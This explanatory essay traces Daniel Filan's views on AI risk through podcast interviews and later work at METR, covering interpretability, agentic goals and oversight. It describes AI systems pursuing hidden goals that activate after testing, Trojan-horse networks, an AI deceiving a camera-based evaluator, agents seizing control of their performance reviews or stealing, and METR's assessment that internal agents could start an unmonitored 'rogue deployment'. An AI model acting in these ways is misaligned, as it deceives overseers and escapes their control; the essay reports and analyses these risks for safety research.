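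Many readers thought the task was impossible or badly defined. One suggested that some of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no simpler explanation for the weights. This is a version of the "spaghetti code" objection, and it would still apply if intelligence had a simple core but the network's skill lay mostly in such details. Others questioned what it means for a program to "know" something. Filan replied that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the challenge.

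Some readers proposed the easier goal of a system that could answer any question about what the program knew, so that nobody had to hold all of it in their head. Filan wondered whether it would nearly be enough for a Go professional to learn everything the program knew about the game, and added, "I bet they could."

### The cost objection since 2025

Mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, recorded in July 2025. Filan's reply that few people had tried to understand neural networks was much weaker by then than in 2020. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but he no longer saw a way to understand them deeply and reliably before competition led companies to deploy human-level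 or superhuman systems.

This is close to Shah's position. It is one specialist's judgement, but he is well placed to know the difficulties and has little incentive to exaggerate them. Wiblin added that even nearly complete understanding would not be enough for the kind of check Filan wanted, because if researchers understood 90% of a model, any deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda did not expect any other safety method to provide a guarantee either, and recommended using several imperfect ones together.

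Partial understanding has proved useful and sometimes cheap. Nanda's team detected harmful requests with probes, which are simple statistical tests for a pattern in a model's internal numbers. The probes were 99.9% accurate, even on requests worded to get around the model's usual refusals. They cost so little that a company could run them on every request, while having a second language model check each one might cost 100 times as much. In another experiment, teams competed to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and the winners used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler features. These uses resemble those Shah listed in 2020.

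However, sparse autoencoders take a lot of storage and computation to make. Making a set for one family of models, Gemma 2, took Nanda's team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than probes when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

Researchers have also made some progress on the kind of problem Filan set in the Go challenge. Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that no human had discovered, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. People can therefore learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman game program, though this is far from learning all of it.

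Some researchers are still pursuing the more ambitious goal. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan for tools that would work out a model's algorithms during training and flag signs of deception. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet". If computers could do most of that work, Shah's estimate of $2.5 million would no longer be a good guide to the cost, because nearly all of it was for researchers' time.

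## From December 2020: what he has said on AXRP and while at MATS and METR

In his 2020 post, Filan largely took the danger from AI for granted because he thought others had argued for it better. In July 2021, he argued much of the case himself in *10 - AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of advanced AI, and she had been looking for weak points in the case that AI might kill everyone. Filan defended that case at most steps, often in the first person.

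### Why training might produce agents with the wrong goals

Grace was unsure that advanced AI would pursue goals in a dangerous way, and thought it might only react to situations, as an insect does, in more and more elaborate ways. Filan answered that training searches a large class of possible networks for one that does well at a task, and that being an agent is a good way to do well. An agent works out the ways it could reach a goal and takes the best one. That procedure is also short to write down. For example, writing a loop that tries every possible way of playing Go is much easier than listing the right move in every position.

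Grace replied that a short program can take a long time to run, and that it is wasteful for a system to recompute what it could simply know. This is a weakness in the Go example, since a loop over every possible game would never finish. Filan agreed that no one would want a system that works out the whole world from scratch every morning. He still thought training would find agent-like networks more easily, because they are simpler or because there are more of them at a given level of performance. He hedged this with "I kind of think that", and said it was hard to be exact without a definition of an agent, which he had asked theorists for the year before. Without that definition, nobody can check his claim by counting how many of the networks that perform well are agents.

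They also discussed why an agent with a harmless goal might behave badly. Filan's example was an AI asked to make him a burrito. Grace suggested that the AI might score one point if the burrito exists and zero if it doesn't. Its expected score is then the probability that the burrito exists, so it gains by raising that probability from 99% to 99.9%. Filan thought this was the most robust reason to expect trouble, since there is always a little more certainty to gain. Grace pointed out that in practice it may be easy to build something that fetches a burrito and then stops.

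Filan's larger worry was the one behind his doctoral research, that developers cannot learn from tests which goal a system has. One goal that would pass the tests is to behave well until it is definitely 2023 and then run wild. This resembles his network that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, but is simpler. He was clear that the argument works only if the range of goals that look good in testing is far wider than the range people could live with, but he did not try to show that it is.

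By then, many people in the field distinguished this problem from the older one of writing human values down in a program. Filan told Grace, in what he called a rant, that he saw both as the difficulty of writing a program that gives an agent the motivations you want. He also mentioned that he had changed his mind "about some things", but did not name them.

Grace's best counterexample was software that generates pictures of faces. It learns only an approximation of what a face looks like, yet its pictures mostly look right, so perhaps an AI with approximately human goals would be mostly fine. She accepted that a system whose goals only looked right in testing would be a different and more serious case. Filan then conceded that "we haven't seen the most worrying versions of this problem". Systems trained on Atari games had found ways to cheat the simulator, but none had played Atari properly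 for a month and then started trying to play chess.

### Whether such a system could take over

A system with bad goals causes a catastrophe only if it can achieve them. Grace wondered how much better than humans a system could become at the tasks that matter. Filan answered that people are still getting better at mathematics, with no limit in sight. He argued similarly that countries have become better armed and better at resisting invasion, but others still sometimes conquer them, which suggests that attackers have improved too.

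Grace also doubted that intelligence brings power as directly as the usual story assumes, because the cleverest people do not run the world and anyone who wants a powerful position needs other people's trust. Filan thought very competent people were much more likely than others to succeed spectacularly. He also thought that comparing clever people with less clever ones understated the gap, and that it was better to compare people with dogs: "I'm not that good at tricking people and I've tricked dogs". Grace answered that dogs can barely communicate and have few concepts, while humans watch for deception and warn each other.

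Filan accepted that a system would have to trick some people and move faster than the rest. He thought it could find very good options among things people already allow, because nobody has thought of every terrible thing the rules permit. Grace pointed out that people often change the rules when somebody exploits a loophole. Filan agreed that the system would have to go very quickly from looking harmless to being in control, and Grace added that it might instead do so unnoticed.

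His argument therefore depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. He had also relied on the possibility of sudden change in 2020, when he rejected the idea of fixing problems as they appeared. He gave Grace a reason to expect AI to improve quickly. Better machine learning seems to lead to further improvements in machine learning much more directly than better bread leads to better baking, where the bread makes people healthier and they may then invent better methods. He admitted that this was "less compelling now that it's out of my head". Grace replied that programmers have long written software that helps them write better software, and the results have not been terrifying so far.

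AI Impacts had also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, and found about ten large ones in 38 trends. Filan concluded that nobody should expect a jump in a randomly chosen technology, but it isn't crazy to expect one given a decent argument. Grace agreed, and added that a jump at one particular level of progress, such as human ability, is much less likely than a jump at some point. Filan accepted this, at least as a starting assumption before considering evidence specific to AI.

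Filan based his argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities on his belief that intelligence has a simple core. If it does, researchers might discover the key algorithm one day and have a far more capable system the next. Grace suggested that humans may owe their success to communication and accumulated culture, in which case the quick rise from apes to humans is poor evidence for a simple algorithm.

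In December 2021, Filan raised the idea with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, saying that there was "some reason" to think intelligence is simple. Christiano had no firm opinion about that, but thought it would matter less than Filan supposed, because an industry that has spent billions of dollars on a problem has rarely overlooked one small thing that makes a huge difference. A clever algorithm that helped as much as a computer ten times larger would be an exceptional find. Christiano still expected only about one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, so there might be little time to react even without a sudden discovery.

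### Theft, the law and obedience

Grace described a gentler way for people to lose the future, in which AI systems respect property, trade with humans and gradually become much richer than humans. Filan told her that "the thing we should worry about is AI theft". He had no strong reason to think badly motivated systems would respect property rights, and expected them to steal instead.

Grace suggested that developers might at least get AI to obey the law, which is how society usually deals with people who don't share its values. Filan pointed out that people don't control dangerous animals that way. He thought that anyone who could build a system that robustly obeys the law would have solved "most to all of the problem", which he expected to be hard.

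Grace was not reassured, because law-abiding AI systems might take the rest of the universe and leave humans on one planet, slightly richer than now, until the sun kills them. Filan said this did not seem much like extinction. Grace replied that if the AI systems did nothing that people cared about, humanity would still have lost nearly all the value the future could have held, and he agreed. Her scenario also fits his own definition of existential catastrophe. He said he had been relaxed about it partly because, once an AI reliably obeys the law, making it do a great deal of good might not be much harder. Grace was less certain of this, and he gave no argument for it.

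More than four years later, in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi, the chief of staff of Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers. Assadi's proposal to give AI systems property rights directly addresses the worry about theft that Filan had raised with Grace.

In March 2022, in *13 - First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan raised the fear that obedient AI would turn powerful people into tyrants. Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wanted systems to obey people with legitimate authority, such as elected officials, and only within limits. Filan mentioned the alternative of aligning AI with humanity as a whole or with objective moral truth, but Ngo did not want researchers to have to solve morality as well as alignment. Filan attributed both the fear and the alternative to "some people", so the exchange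 does not show how worried he was himself. He had set deliberate misuse aside in 2020.

### Why anyone would build a dangerous system

In 2020 Filan had assumed that developers would not release a system they could easily tell would be disastrous. He pressed two guests on a similar point. Christiano had described AI systems that care only about their performance reviews. If one cheats to get a good weekly review, its developers can judge it over a month instead, and later over a year. Each change stops the cheating they have seen. But the systems still care only about the review, and might eventually seize permanent control of the reviewing. Filan found it strange that people would apply a fix when they could predict that the worst outcome would still be possible, and asked, "Why would people do something so transparently silly?"

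Christiano answered that it would not look silly at the time. The systems would have caused no serious trouble so far, and nobody would know whether they could carry out an irreversible takeover. Refusing to use them would be expensive, and each company could say that a less careful one would go ahead anyway. When Filan asked what the COVID-19 pandemic had taught him, Christiano said that governments had failed to do many things that would have seemed obvious in advance. He said this should settle the argument with people who ask why future developers wouldn't "just" do the sensible thing.

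Three months later, Filan asked Ngo why somebody who had heard the arguments about dangerous AI would turn such a system on anyway. Ngo said that many people would not believe the arguments, because the predicted behaviour is unlike anything earlier systems have shown. Others would believe them but fear losing a race to a rival company or country, and would cut corners.

Filan didn't dispute either answer. Neither refutes his assumption about easy checks, but they make it less reassuring, since Christiano expected the evidence to be unclear and Ngo expected competition to push people ahead despite the evidence.

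Filan gave no probability of catastrophe in his conversations with Grace, Christiano and Ngo, and he does not seem to have published one elsewhere. Christiano, not Filan, said that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. The time Filan spends on a danger also does not show how likely he thinks it is. He made this point to Christiano about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, saying that readers easily find estimates of likelihood in it that Bostrom took care not to make.

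### Theory: what counts as optimising

Filan's most technical disagreement with Christiano was about the kind of definition he had asked for in 2020. He began by doubting that a trained network has separate beliefs and desires, as the philosopher David Hume thought people do, since it is "just a bunch of numbers". Christiano agreed that talk of intentions was shorthand, and offered a definition of optimisation that doesn't use it.

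Suppose a computer outputs either 0 or 1, and Christiano doesn't know which is more likely to lead to human extinction. If seeing it output 1 makes him think that 1 is probably more dangerous, then from his point of view the output is optimised for extinction. Filan observed that two people with different background knowledge could reach opposite verdicts and both be right. Christiano agreed, and said there was no further fact about whether the output was optimised for extinction.

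Under Filan's 2020 classification, the definition is subjective, so it could not support a zero-shot check by itself. He also objected directly that the definition seems to imply the system isn't optimising for disaster if an observer is already certain that the result will be "some sort of hell world", because learning the output then changes nothing.

Christiano replied that a designer can be sure of disaster without knowing how it will happen. The designer might not know which messages an AI will send over the internet, or which messages would be deadly, and still be confident that the ones it sends will be deadly. This reply deals with cases in which some messages would be safe. If every possible message led to disaster, there would still be no optimisation under the definition, though the choice of message would also make no difference. Filan then suggested that the direction of the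 correlation might correspond to a system's motives and its strength to the system's capabilities. Christiano broadly agreed, but expected real networks to have fragmented minds with no coherent set of beliefs. If he is right, it will be harder for developers to identify the parts that work like beliefs or preferences, which Filan had hoped they could do.

Christiano also disagreed with Filan about when theory is useful. Filan had wanted theorists and people who examine networks to guide each other from the start. Christiano preferred to work on a concrete problem until it required a better understanding of something like optimisation, because until then nobody knows what the theory is for. When Filan asked where the opposite approach works, Christiano guessed that it might suit fields where people observe nature instead of designing algorithms. Interpretability may be one of those fields,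 since nobody designs the algorithm inside a trained network.

Ngo was more critical of theories about ideal agents. He called AIXI, which Filan had cited in 2020 as a sign of progress, "kind of dubious", and compared such work to designing a train by studying what happens near the speed of light. Filan argued on behalf of people who study ideal agents that if he can think of a strategy such an agent would use, an AI at least as capable as he is can think of it too, and training will favour the strategy if it helps the AI score well.

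Ngo replied that an AI able to think of a strategy may not want to use it. People have bred dogs for a long time, and in theory a dog that took over the world could have as many descendants as it liked, but breeding has not given dogs that ambition. Filan restated this as the claim that developers will not train systems all the way to the best possible score, and Ngo agreed. Filan did not say whether he was persuaded.

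### Interpretability and work at METR

Filan's guests disagreed about interpretability, the research he had put most of his hopes in. Christiano named it first among other people's work that excited him. He imagined an AI that people judge by what a camera shows. It builds a pleasant village in front of the camera while everything out of view goes badly. The AI must know what is out of view, since it works to keep the camera from turning. A tool that could read that knowledge would expose the deception, and Christiano knew of few other credible ways to do so.

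Ngo doubted that interpretability could advance as fast as the networks were growing, and noted that their design changes every few years. When Filan asked whether people could manage without interpretability, Ngo said they might need it if alignment is very hard, but that he focused on the cases where they would not.

In July 2021, Filan was a guest on the Towards Data Science podcast for an hour-long episode about looking inside neural networks, which Podknife lists as *92. Daniel Filan* (2021). He returned to the subject in February 2023, interviewing Neel Nanda on AXRP. Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version, which is close to what Filan had wanted in 2018.

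Three months later Filan interviewed Stephen Casper, his former intern and co-author at Berkeley, about a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in networks. The network triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would be an extreme Trojan horse. Such a benchmark lets researchers measure how often their tools succeed on easier cases, where they already know what is hidden.

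Ngo's main hope was that AI systems would eventually do much of the safety research. Filan replied that an AI good at safety research would have to plan well and understand people, since without that understanding it could not tell safety research from an effort to make the AI blue. He said there was "some worry" that these two abilities together are enough for a system to start treating people as means to its ends. Ngo agreed that nobody could simply ask an AI to solve alignment and trust the answer, but thought better supervision might make the plan workable.

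At METR, Filan worked on the appendices to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By then, companies were using AI agents for much of their internal work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents in the study plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing.

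That conclusion is METR's, but it bears on a simplification Filan made in 2020, when he treated "before deployment" and "before the system can cause a catastrophe" as the same moment. The agents METR studied were already in use inside the companies that built them, so a check just before public release would come too late to stop a rogue deployment there.
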